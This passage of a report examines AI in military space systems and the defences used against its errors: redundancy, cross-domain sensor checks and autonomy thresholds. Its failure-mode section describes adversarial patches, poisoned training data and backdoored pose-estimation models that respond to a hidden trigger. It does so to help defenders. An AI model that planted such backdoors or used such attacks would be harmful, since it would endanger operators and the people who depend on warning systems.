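# Redundancy, cross-checking and cautious action thresholds for AI in military space systems

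## What AI does in military space systems and what the three defences are

Armed forces use satellites to detect missile launches, carry communications, supply navigation signals and photograph the ground. They also monitor each other's satellites, since a spacecraft that can change its orbit can approach another one and interfere with it. This work produces more data than people can read in time, and military organisations are handing some of it to artificial intelligence (AI). In this field AI mostly means machine learning, which *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a report for the United Nations disarmament research institute, describes as algorithms that identify patterns in data and make predictions from them.

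The AI's outputs can be wrong by accident, or because an adversary has tampered with what the sensors detect. Engineers cannot rule out either, so they try to limit the damage. They add spare equipment and models, check reports against a physically different kind of sensor, and write rules that require strong evidence before a system acts alone.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025) discusses the difference between AI and autonomy, and notes that AI in space systems is not new. A satellite that shuts down its instruments when the battery runs low is acting autonomously on a fixed rule, without AI, while a model that ranks alerts for an analyst uses AI but doesn't act on its own. The defences matter most when a system combines the two, so that a machine's judgement leads to an action with little or no human checking.

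### Four jobs

Missile warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and ground radars that pick up the missile later in its flight. An AI tool takes these detections and judges whether a launch has taken place, where it happened, what type of missile it was and what course the missile is on. Fox News' *Pentagon pursues AI for space war to stop anti-satellite weapons* quoted a Missile Defense Agency official as saying that the satellite's alert goes down to command and control, computers evaluate it, the alert passes through the missile defence system, and a formula gives the missile's speed, trajectory and point of impact. Commanders who believe the report may ready interceptors, order people into shelter and, in the worst case, consider retaliation. If the system misses a real attack and commanders trust it, they lose the minutes in which any of these actions could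 help.

Tracking objects in orbit, which the military calls space domain awareness, means keeping a catalogue of them and noticing when something changes. The AI receives the catalogue along with radar and telescope measurements, and it outputs an alert that an object has manoeuvred, released something or come unusually close to another. LeoLabs, an American company with its own radar network, describes its Delta product in these terms in ExecutiveBiz's *LeoLabs Launches AI-Powered Delta System for Space Threat Detection*. AI is attractive for this work because of the volume of data. A speaker quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that a person facing too much data "picks their favorite rather than leveraging the suite". Operators who believe an alert will usually point more sensors at the object first, and may then move the satellite that seems to be in danger. An unnecessary move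 uses fuel, and an alert that wrongly names a culprit can cause a dispute between states.

AI can also steer a spacecraft near others, and here its output takes effect without a person having to accept it. The software uses camera images, range measurements and navigation signals to compute a state estimate, which is an estimate of the spacecraft's position, speed and orientation, and then outputs thruster commands. If the estimate is wrong, the thrusters still fire, and the spacecraft may collide with another satellite or approach it in a way that its owner takes for an attack.

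The argument for letting a spacecraft decide for itself is that it saves time. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega point out that a weapon heading for a satellite in low orbit may leave only minutes to respond, so waiting for orders from the ground could be disastrous. They also warn that AI is probabilistic and can behave unpredictably, and that the powerful processors sophisticated AI needs do not yet tolerate radiation well enough. Wang (2026), in *On-Orbit Space AI*, a survey of algorithms for satellite constellations, adds that radiation can flip bits, crash a computer or silently corrupt its data while the communication links keep working normally.

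The last job is recommending or allocating responses. The AI receives alerts from the other jobs and a list of the available means of response, and it outputs a ranked set of options or an assignment of interceptors to targets. The assignment matters because, according to Military Times, interceptors such as the Patriot are expensive and always in short supply, and operators must decide quickly where to use them. An interceptor fired at a false target is unavailable when a real target arrives. Every mistake in the earlier jobs also carries over to this one, because the software receives alerts as inputs and has no independent basis for rejecting them. People have little time to catch these mistakes. Christopher Bogdan, a retired general then working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told Fox News that the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting against an anti-satellite missile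 must fit into about 10 to 15 minutes.

### What is in service, in testing and only requested

The U.S. Space Force sorts its AI into three tiers, according to *The Guardian’s Edge*, an article from Space Systems Command, which buys and develops the service's equipment. Enterprise AI consists of general-purpose tools open to everyone in the department, much like a word processor. Functional AI serves a particular profession, such as a model trained on the procurement regulations. Mission-specific AI solves one critical problem for one unit. The Space Force Association carried the article on 24 February 2026.

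For the enterprise tier, the command names a platform that the department has already rolled out. For the mission-specific tier, where all four jobs belong, it gives only examples, which "could include" a tool to analyse signs of a coming launch and an application that helps a missile-warning unit tell what type of missile it is tracking. These examples don't show that any unit has such a tool, so the tiers are not an inventory of tools in use.

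Most of what is publicly known to be in service is automation, some of it quite old-fashioned. An official of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops* that automation had cut one crew from about 17 people to three, who operate an entire constellation. In missile warning, *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the military's media service DVIDS, credits a junior operator with beating an automated task "100% of the time" and so improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The profile is meant to praise her, gives no count of trials and does not call the automation AI, but it is a useful reminder that automation does not always outperform people. The sensors are changing too. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era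 Missile Warning Satellites*, reported on 1 October that the Space Force had retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites while it prepares to field a new warning architecture.

Several systems have reached testing, but the nearest example of AI steering a spacecraft flies only in simulation. TALOS, an agent built by Slingshot Aerospace, learns from the recorded behaviour of real spacecraft and imitates their manoeuvres so that US Space Force members can train against it. *Slingshot to embed AI agent in US Space Force space warfare training* (Oxford, 2026) reported that the service's training command had already tried TALOS and that Slingshot would build it into the training system over 18 months under a new $27 million contract. The Space Force has also launched a prototype manoeuvrable satellite for practising attack and defence in orbit, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Orbital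 Warfare Delta Testing Maneuverable Satellite* (2026), but a manoeuvrable satellite does not necessarily use AI to steer.

The Air Force and Space Force tested software for recommending responses in a two-week experiment known as MASH, held at a centre in Nevada. Siegel's *In the Seat* describes six industry teams and one military team writing programs to propose actions and match them with suitable capabilities. An Air Force colonel explained that his battle managers have no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation, so the computers were meant to prepare "the highest quality menu of decisions" for a commander who does.

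OrbitGuard, a tracking tool from the company MSBAI, is still in development. MSBAI has an 18-month, $1.2 million DoD contract for a prototype that combines fixed rules with learned models to flag anomalies and manoeuvres (Oxford, 2025, *MSBAI wins DoD contract to accelerate OrbitGuard for space situational awareness*).

The military has so far only asked for some other AI capabilities. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025) calls for early research into AI on board spacecraft, including software to predict threats. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, sought software to merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026.

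The request requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two seconds. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in ordinary conditions and bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Its alerts must include a confidence score, visible reasoning and a record of where the data came from. They must also support workflows in which an analyst handles each alert, a person supervises and can step in, or everything is automated.

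The request sets no comparable numerical limit on how often an alert may be wrong or how many real events the software may miss. Vendors must document their models and test data so that the government can evaluate them, but the request lists a demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative operational cases only as a feature that would distinguish one bid from another. A later contract could add error limits. Under the current request, the same confidence score could go to an analyst with time to question it or directly to another machine.

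The range of possible responses has also grown, or at least more of it has become public. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, announced that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons" able to protect American forces from hostile action, according to ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026). A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that combatant commands can direct their use for offence as well as defence. *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Meink would not disclose the weapons' type, number or launch dates, or say whether they had been tested. The U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) reports that he warned of "AI-enabled threats" in the same speech, but nothing he or the spokesperson said in these accounts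 connects AI to the American weapons. The announcement does establish that a report of a hostile approach in orbit could now lead to the use of an on-orbit weapon.

Information about other countries' programmes comes mainly from American intelligence. The 2026 edition of the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Challenges to Security in Space* counts more than 510 Chinese surveillance satellites, according to The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026). The report also describes an experimental Chinese satellite, TJS-3, that came within 10 kilometres of other countries' spacecraft several times in 2023. As summarised in The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons*, that passage does not specify whether software or a ground crew steered the satellite.

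### How to describe an error

A channel is one path from sensor through processing to a report. For example, a telescope, the computer that cleans up its images and the model that interprets them make up one channel. A false alarm is a report of an event that did not happen, and a missed detection is a real event that the system fails to report. Designers can usually reduce one by changing how readily the software reports events, but this increases the other.

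A single accuracy figure doesn't show that trade. MSBAI claims that OrbitGuard detects anomalies with 94 to 98 percent accuracy across about 15,000 objects. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy means the share of objects judged correctly in one pass through the catalogue. The software would then misjudge 300 objects at 98 percent and 900 at 94 percent. If only 15 objects had manoeuvred, software that never reported anything would miss all 15 but judge the other 14,985 correctly. It would score 99.9 percent, which is higher than the accuracy claimed for OrbitGuard.

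Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model issues 200 alerts, each with 90 percent confidence. If 180 prove true, the model is well calibrated. If only 120 do, a user should treat its "90 percent" as 60 percent. The Defense Innovation Unit's request requires a confidence score but does not require it to be calibrated, although an automated workflow that acts on the score depends on its calibration.

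### One case and three defences

In an invented case, an early-warning satellite watches for missile launches from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. An AI on the ground, working from telescope images, reports that an unknown object is approaching the satellite. The object could be a weapon, an inspection satellite behaving much as TJS-3 did, a piece of debris or nothing at all. A false alarm could lead the operators to move the satellite for no reason, perhaps interrupting its watch, or to attack something harmless. A missed detection could mean losing the satellite, and with it part of their ability to see a missile attack coming.

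Redundancy means having more sensors, computers or models than the task needs, so that the system still works if one fails. Here the operators might have a second telescope follow the object, run the calculation on a second computer and give the images to a separately trained model. Redundancy is meant to handle isolated faults. These can cause false alarms, as when a damaged detector shows a moving dot where there is none, or missed detections, as when a computer crashes while a real object approaches.

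Cross-domain verification means checking a report from one kind of sensor against evidence from a physically different kind. The telescopes detect reflected sunlight, so the operators would check whether a radar, which sends out its own radio signal and times the echo, detects an object on the same path. This guards against errors that every sensor of one type might share, such as a lighting effect that causes the same false detection in both telescopes. Its main purpose in this case is to keep a false alarm from being accepted as real, although a radar can also detect an object that the telescopes missed. Missile warning uses a form of cross-domain verification called dual phenomenology, in which infrared satellites and ground radars must both detect the event.

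An autonomy threshold is the confidence and the set of conditions required before a system may take a given action without a person. Operators might let the software point another sensor at the object on weak evidence, require much stronger evidence before it moves the satellite, and never let it use a weapon by itself. Below the threshold, the system defers by passing the case to a person or asking for more data. This defence is meant to stop a false alarm that got past the other two from leading to a wrong action. The threshold must not be too high, however, because a system that waits for near-certainty may respond too late to a real attack. For weapons, military rules on human judgement may require a person's decision however confident the software is.

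## Listing the ways an AI output can be wrong or manipulated

Before choosing among these defences, a designer needs a list of the failures they have to catch. Each entry should give the point where a problem enters the system, what it changes, whether it tends to cause false alarms or missed detections, and what a defender might notice. Without the list, a designer can easily duplicate protection against one failure and overlook another. For example, adding a second onboard computer does not help against a decoy, because both computers process the same image of it.

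### Following the data

One way to build the list is to follow the data from the scene to the display and ask what could corrupt them at each step. In the invented case of the early-warning satellite, suppose a patrol satellite carries the telescope watching it. A small neural network on board the patrol satellite selects which images to send to the ground, where the main model interprets them. A neural network is a model made of many simple calculations arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output.

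The approaching object may be in shadow, or it may be a decoy. The telescope's detector may have a damaged pixel, or a laser may flood it with light. Radiation may change a number stored in the onboard computer or halt the program. Interference on the radio link may delay or destroy images, and an attacker with access to the link could replay old ones. The ground software may attach the wrong time to an image and so match a real sighting to the wrong object in the catalogue. The model may misjudge an object unlike any in its training data. The display may present old data as current, or show an attack that isn't happening, as American warning displays did in 1980 because of a faulty chip.

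The designer also has to trace each stage the model goes through: data collection, training, storage, upload to the computer and, probably, later updates. An attacker who tampers with any of these stages can manipulate the model's output without touching the live data.

The list should also include equipment at the edges of the system. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (Lin, Abney and colleagues, 2024) divides a space system into launch, ground, space, user and link segments. It cites the cyberattack on the communications company Viasat, which Russia reportedly carried out about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The attack hit modems and routers on the ground and cut off satellite internet without directly targeting a satellite.

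### Random hardware faults

A charged particle passing through a memory chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. *Neuromorphic Satellite Intelligence* (2026) calculates the expected number of flips by multiplying the rate per bit by the number of bits and the duration. For an orbit 600 kilometres up, it assumes about one flip per 100 million bits per day. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) cites roughly half that rate for one commercial type of memory in geostationary orbit.

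A hypothetical model with 5 million 8-bit weights has 40 million bits. At the low-orbit rate, radiation would flip 0.4 bits a day, or about 146 a year if nothing repaired them. A flip is very unlikely during the fraction of a second the model takes to process one image. But the weights stay in memory, so a damaged weight can affect every later image until someone reloads a clean copy.

Many bit flips do little harm. Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by one step out of 256, while flipping the highest bit changes it by 128. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which single flips in the highest bits made a network's output nearly random. However, a bit's position does not reliably predict the damage. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) cites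 research in which flipping a higher bit was often no more damaging than flipping a lower one, because later calculations masked the change. A fault outside the weights can be worse. According to *Safe-NEureka*, one fault in a shared part of the chip, such as the scheduler that assigns work, can spread to several processing units.

Particle-beam tests show how such faults can look from outside. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, fired about 43 billion protons per square centimetre at a commercial chip while it ran a network that sorts small photographs into categories. In one episode, the network assigned 39 inputs in a row to a category that none of the test images belonged to, while still delivering answers at its normal pace. A monitor that only checked whether the computer was running would have missed this.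 The test used ten images, and neither the chip nor the network was protected against radiation, so it shows that silent corruption can happen, but not how often it would happen on a hardened military satellite.

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) exposed a network that recognises handwritten digits to a neutron beam. Its accuracy started at about 82 percent and stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes. Over about seven hours of these runs, the team counted 492 flipped bits in one configuration. The network was using only about 4 percent of the memory where the flips were counted, so roughly 20 of them would have landed where they could affect it. Accuracy fell abruptly in two of six longer runs, which lasted about four hours each.

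The team then built a simulation from the flip rate it had measured. The simulation produced mostly gradual decline, and the researchers concluded that it probably left out whatever had caused the sudden failures. A designer who relied on the simulation alone would expect a warning period that might never come. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that beam tests are closer to real conditions but reveal little about how a fault spreads inside the chip. Recognizing handwritten digits is also a much simpler task than guiding a spacecraft.

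Ma and Bloom tested their repair method only in software, simulating radiation strikes on a model's stored weights. A third of the strikes flipped more than one bit. They compared the method with a standard code that corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit ones, measuring how much longer each let the memory go between clean reloads. When they tolerated a 5 percent rise in the model's error, the standard code extended the interval by a factor of 1.62 and their method by 2.04. With a 50 percent rise, the factors were 1.07 and 1.96. They did not simulate faults in the calculations themselves, so the results don't cover every effect of radiation. Still, a specification that requires only "error correction" may provide less protection than it seems to, and Ma and Bloom note that the commercial memory in small satellites typically has no error correction.

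Radiation can also corrupt the software meant to detect faults. Greco (2025), in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model*, simulated bit flips and other errors inside a neural network that looks for anomalies in satellite data. The anomaly detector therefore needs its own entry on the failure list.

### Conditions absent from training

A model can be wrong even when every component works and nobody is interfering. For example, pose estimation software, which works out another object's position and orientation, has few real images to train on. According to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025), engineers usually generate a large set of training images from a computer model of the target spacecraft. The network then has to work on a real object, whose surfaces and lighting may differ from those in the computer model.

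A better camera does not necessarily solve this. Conventional cameras struggle with the large changes in light and fast apparent motion found in orbit, so some researchers use event cameras, which cope better with the light and record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. *Direct Regression and Geometric Recovery for Event-based Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026), which compares two event-based systems on a benchmark, reports that event-based networks face a severe gap between simulated training data and real conditions.

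Conditions can also change after launch, as detectors age and other countries launch satellites of new designs. In the invented case, a model that has never processed images of a new inspection satellite might label it as debris, which would be a missed detection. It might do so with high confidence, because engineers could only check its calibration on the kinds of objects they had images of. A defender might notice that the input differs from the training data, or that the supposed debris has changed its orbit without a collision. A second model may not help if it learned from the same images.

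### False physical inputs

An adversary can manipulate an AI output by changing the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor, without altering the software. Examples in *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2023, since revised to cover incidents up to 2026) include painted decoys, suspected laser illumination of satellites in 2006 and counterfeit navigation signals.

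Attacks on a system's inputs differ a great deal in how easily a defender would notice them. A laser strong enough to dazzle a telescope leaves a saturated image, so the operators know they have lost their view, but they could miss a detection while the telescope is blinded. A decoy produces a sharp, undamaged image of something false, and checks on the camera or the computer will find nothing wrong. It may deceive a human analyst as well as the model. The defender has to look for a property of the real object that the decoy doesn't copy, such as its temperature or radar echo. Counterfeit navigation signals can also appear normal at the receiver, and a defender may find them only by comparing the reported position with readings from other instruments.

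Accidents can have similar effects, as when sunlight glints off a harmless object, so the defence should not depend on proving hostile intent.

### Inputs altered to mislead a model

An adversary can also craft an input, called an adversarial example, that exploits the way a particular model interprets data. The adversary may place a pattern on a real object or alter the image file after the camera has recorded it. The main practical difference from a good decoy is that a person looking at the same image might still recognise the object.

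Radar images are vulnerable too. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) tested altered images from synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. The alterations caused missed detections, false alarms and lower confidence scores. They also worked on detectors of different designs, so replacing one model with another would not necessarily remove the problem. The paper presents physical use only as a possibility, and an attack that alters an image is weaker evidence than one that alters a real radar echo.

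*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines that gap for ordinary cameras. The researchers designed patterns on a computer, then printed them and placed them in real surroundings to test a system that detects vehicles in aerial images. They describe physical attacks on aerial imagery as relatively little explored. A satellite views the ground from much farther away and through the whole atmosphere, so even a strong result from the air would not show whether such patterns work from orbit.

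In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024), Thummala, Sharma and colleagues simulated two attacks using NASA's open-source flight software and a NASA platform for experiments with onboard AI. One attack added heavy random noise to real footage from the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars before the images reached a crater detector. The detector then failed to find the craters, and a lander relying on it could have chosen an unsafe site.

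This demonstration shows how a corrupted image can affect a landing decision, but it provides little evidence about subtle deception. The noise was visible, so a basic image-quality check could have raised an alarm. The crater detector was a stand-in for the rover's real navigation system, and the attack began with malicious software already running on board. A defender could compare the image that left the camera with the image that reached the model.

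### Corrupted training data, updates and ground systems

An attacker with access to the training process may poison the model by corrupting the data it learns from. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning, in which the model works normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose, and then gives a wrong answer.

*6DAttack* (2025) studied backdoors in pose estimation for general objects, not spacecraft. The attacker wants a model that performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary images but shifts its estimate of position and orientation when a particular object, the trigger, is in view. The study assumes that the attacker alters only a small number of training samples and has no access to the training process. If such an attack worked on a docking system, a standard accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor, because the test images would not contain the trigger.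 A defender would need to check where the training data came from and search for hidden triggers. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) covers a competition, backed by the European Space Agency, to find such triggers in forecasting models.

The second simulated attack by Thummala and colleagues was much cruder. They trained a navigation model on sensor data from a suborbital flight, then changed one training setting and retrained it. The average squared error in its predictions rose from about zero to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A simple check that values are physically possible would catch errors of that size. The unattacked model also failed badly when the researchers chose a poor setting, so the result mostly shows that the method is fragile to changes in its settings. To do this to a real spacecraft, an attacker would need to be able to rewrite its storage.

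Thummala and colleagues argue that an attacker with that much access would have little reason to use subtle tricks, since they could replace or delete the model. Ordinary security on the ground is therefore part of defending the AI. A defender might notice an unexpected upload, or a stored model that no longer matches its approved copy. That comparison doesn't help if the approved copy was already poisoned when it arrived from a supplier, and buyers of commercial components often cannot inspect the model inside.

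Updates after launch create the same exposure again. Wang recommends releasing them in stages, recording each change and keeping a way to return to the previous version. Mattar, Piranda and colleagues (2025), in *What is Cybersecurity in Space?*, found no clear method for training, updating and validating attack-detection models once a satellite is in orbit. A designer may therefore have to treat every update as a new model and test it again.

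### Looking for gaps and ranking the entries

Published taxonomies help a designer find entries that tracing the data path missed. The best known is SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of ways to attack space systems. *Temporal Risk on Satellites* (2026) explains that SPARTA places each technique on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact, with scores from 1 to 25. Likelihood depends on the attacker's motivation and capability and on the difficulty of the attack. These criteria don't apply to radiation faults, so the designer needs measured failure rates to rank them alongside attacks.

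Thummala and colleagues criticised SPARTA's treatment of AI as it stood in 2024. They wrote that it mentioned poisoned training data mainly as a way to weaken intrusion detection and gave too little attention to misleading a spacecraft's vision. General security methods may leave a similar gap. *FRAME* (2025), which proposes a risk assessment for machine learning, argues that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for these threats.

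Peled and colleagues go further than SPARTA in some respects. Their list of machine-learning weaknesses includes false sensor data, manipulated telemetry, poisoned updates and the limits of onboard hardware. They also describe consequences. For example, a mistaken anomaly detector could put a satellite into safe mode for no reason or miss a real fault. Lin and colleagues instead offer a matrix that can generate more than 4 million prompts for attack scenarios. The matrix is useful for finding unexpected scenarios, but no team could test every prompt, and a prompt is not evidence that an attack is feasible. According to Mattar and colleagues, the field lacks a shared public list of known vulnerabilities.

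There is very little public evidence of attacks on AI aboard operational military satellites. Peled and colleagues compiled more than 200 publicly reported satellite security incidents from 1962 to 2026, and they know of no publicly confirmed case in which adversarial machine learning was the root cause. Attacks on communication links were the most common category. Public reports may over-represent Western operators, and governments may keep other cases secret. Attacks may also be rare because few satellites yet depend on machine-learning models. Designers can't reliably estimate the probability of an attack from this record. Radiation and unfamiliar conditions can cause errors without an adversary, so they belong high on the list however common attacks are.

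The table matches each class with a defence that could catch it. The last column matters most in a review because it gives the condition testers should try to reproduce.

| Class of failure | Defence that could catch it | Why the defence might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware faults | Redundancy: a second computer gives a different answer, or a clean copy of the weights reveals the damage | The fault may lie in a part that both computers share, or in the monitor that compares them |
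| Conditions absent from training | Cross-domain verification, with deferral when the input looks unfamiliar | The other sensor may have no view of the object, and the model may be confidently wrong |
| False physical inputs | Cross-domain verification: a decoy may lack the right heat or radar echo | A good decoy may imitate both properties, or an adversary may disrupt both sensors at once |
| Inputs altered to mislead a model | Cross-domain verification, supported by redundancy through a separately trained model | The same alteration may mislead both models, or the attacker may change the data after the system has merged the sensors |
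| Corrupted training data, updates or ground systems | An autonomy threshold that demands evidence from outside the affected model | A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and an attacker inside the ground system may change the evidence or the threshold itself |

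## Adding redundant sensors, computers and models

A designer who uses redundancy against random hardware faults has to choose how the extra equipment takes over, how many copies to carry and how much the copies should differ. The last choice is the hardest because copies that share a weakness tend to fail together from a single fault, error or attack. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

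### Four ways to use extra equipment

A standby spare takes over when the main unit fails. A cold spare stays switched off, which saves power, but it needs time to start and has no data on the spacecraft's current position or orientation. A hot spare runs all the time and can take over almost immediately. Both depend on detecting the main unit's failure. That is easy when a computer stops responding, but harder when it keeps producing wrong answers, as the chip did in Memon and colleagues' proton test.

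Parallel channels do the same job at the same time, so a comparator can check their outputs against each other. A majority vote uses three or more channels and accepts the answer most of them give.

A dissimilar backup does the same job as the main system in a different way. The Soyuz capsule, for example, can fall back on a simpler ballistic descent if it loses its main attitude control, according to NASA's *HR-31*, a handbook page on the rule that a crewed spacecraft must survive any single failure without catastrophe. Such a backup usually does less than the main system, but a fault in the main system is less likely to affect it.

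Designers can combine these kinds of redundancy. In the invented early-warning satellite example, the patrol satellite might carry a cold spare computer, while the ground station runs three models on every image and decides by a vote of their outputs.

### How many channels

A disagreement between two channels shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault. That is enough if the system can switch to a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough. This is acceptable because the crew can land safely by other means. On a Swedish railway, signals turn red if two programs disagree.

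The early-warning satellite has no equivalent of a red signal, since both moving and staying put could be mistakes. Its operators could combine two channels by a fixed rule, but the rule would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Suppose each channel misses 5 percent of real approaches and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless passes, and that the channels err independently. If the system reports an approach whenever either channel does, it misses only 0.25 percent of real approaches but raises a false alarm on about 2 percent of harmless passes. If it requires both channels to agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 percent but misses rise to almost 10 percent. A majority vote among three such channels misses about 0.7 percent and raises false alarms on about 0.03 percent, both lower than the rates for a single channel.

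Voting is harder when the outputs are numbers. Two correct programs can do the steps of a distance calculation in different orders and get slightly different results, and in a trial that preceded Knight and Leveson's experiment, such differences made working programs look faulty. The voter needs a tolerance, which will reject healthy channels if it is too tight and let small errors through if it is too loose. Another option is to take the middle of three values, which limits the influence of one extreme reading.

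Voting also assumes that each channel sends the same report to everyone, but a faulty channel may give different receivers different reports. For example, a weak transmitter can send a signal that one receiver reads as 1 and another as 0. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors send conflicting messages. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when up to f of them are faulty in this way.

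To see why three members can't tolerate one such fault, suppose satellites A, B and C must agree on whether A has detected an object. A is faulty and sends "yes" to B and "no" to C. B and C then exchange the messages they received, so C has a "no" from A and a report from B that A sent "yes". But C would have received the same messages if A were healthy and B had misreported what A sent, in which case C should accept A's "no". B has the same problem with the answers reversed. If each accepts the message it received directly from A, B concludes "yes" and C concludes "no".

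Adding a healthy satellite D solves the problem. B, C and D each pass on what A told them, so all three hold the same three reports and reach the same majority. If D is faulty instead of A, B still has two matching reports, from A and C, against D's false one. Tolerating two faulty satellites would require a group of seven and more rounds of messages. Digital signatures reduce the number of satellites needed, because a satellite cannot alter a signed message it relays without being caught.

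A design with one central voter avoids this problem, but the voter's failure can bring down the whole system. The 3f + 1 condition applies when several computers or satellites each compute the result independently and must act on the same one. Wang includes Byzantine behaviour among the conditions that satellite constellation algorithms may have to withstand.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

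Let r be the probability that one channel works. Assume that three channels fail independently and that the voter never fails. The probability that all three work is r³. The probability that exactly two work is 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three could be the channel that fails. A two-out-of-three vote succeeds in both situations, so the probability R that the system works is

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

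If r is 0.99, then R is 0.9997. A single channel fails 1 time in 100, and the voting system fails about 3 times in 10,000, roughly a 34-fold improvement. Voting does worse than a single channel if each channel works less than half the time, because the majority is then usually wrong. If the voter itself failed once in 1,000 uses, the system would fail about 13 times in 10,000, and most of those failures would come from the voter.

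The assumption of independence has an even larger effect. Suppose r is still 0.99, but one tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. That shared cause occurs 10 times in 10,000, and voting cannot correct for it. Each channel also fails on its own 90 times in 10,000, and two or more do so together about 2.4 times in 10,000. The system therefore fails about 12 times in 10,000, and the improvement over a single channel drops from 34-fold to 8-fold.

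The table extends this illustration to five channels, where three must fail before the vote goes wrong. In every row, each channel fails 100 times in 10,000.

| Share of each channel's failures that hits all channels | Failures per 10,000, three channels | Failures per 10,000, five channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 percent | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 percent | 12 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 51 | 50 |

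Adding two channels cuts the failure rate by a factor of 30 if failures are independent, but achieves almost nothing if a tenth of them are shared across channels. In that case, the designer would do better to spend the money on removing the shared cause.

### Identical backups and different ones

Identical backups can fail in the same way, as they did on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement, had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was a hot spare. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

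The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a function that aligned the units before launch. The function served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight in case of a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. A value related to that speed grew too large for the software to store as a 16-bit integer, and the software responded to the error by shutting down its processor.

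The main computer could not switch to the spare unit, which had stopped for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Both units were still healthy when they shut down. The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to an identical backup makes sense when a unit breaks, but the backup has the same design errors, so a third identical unit and a perfect voter would not have saved the rocket. One of the board's recommendations was that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*.

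Two computers running copies of the same neural network will misjudge an unfamiliar satellite in the same way. NASA describes the general problem as the most insidious kind of software failure. Every copy of a program meets the same unexpected condition, so the checks that normally isolate a bad computer can't single one out.

The Space Shuttle carried a dissimilar backup for this reason. Four of its computers ran the same primary flight software during launch and re-entry. A fifth computer of the same type ran simpler backup software, written by a different contractor. The crew could switch to it by hand if the primary software failed on all four machines. No crew ever had to do so in flight, so the switch was never tested in a real emergency. The arrangement also delayed the Shuttle's first launch by two days in April 1981, because of a timing mismatch between the primary computers and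 the backup.

Different software doesn't help much if both systems depend on something else in common. All five Shuttle computers had the same type of hardware. NASA describes dissimilar systems whose power cables all run through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. It also warns that a manual override may fail if the crew's commands pass through the misbehaving software. For the early-warning satellite, a reviewer would check whether channels that look separate on a diagram share a clock, power supply, communication link or object catalogue.

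### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes, which many engineers once assumed they would.

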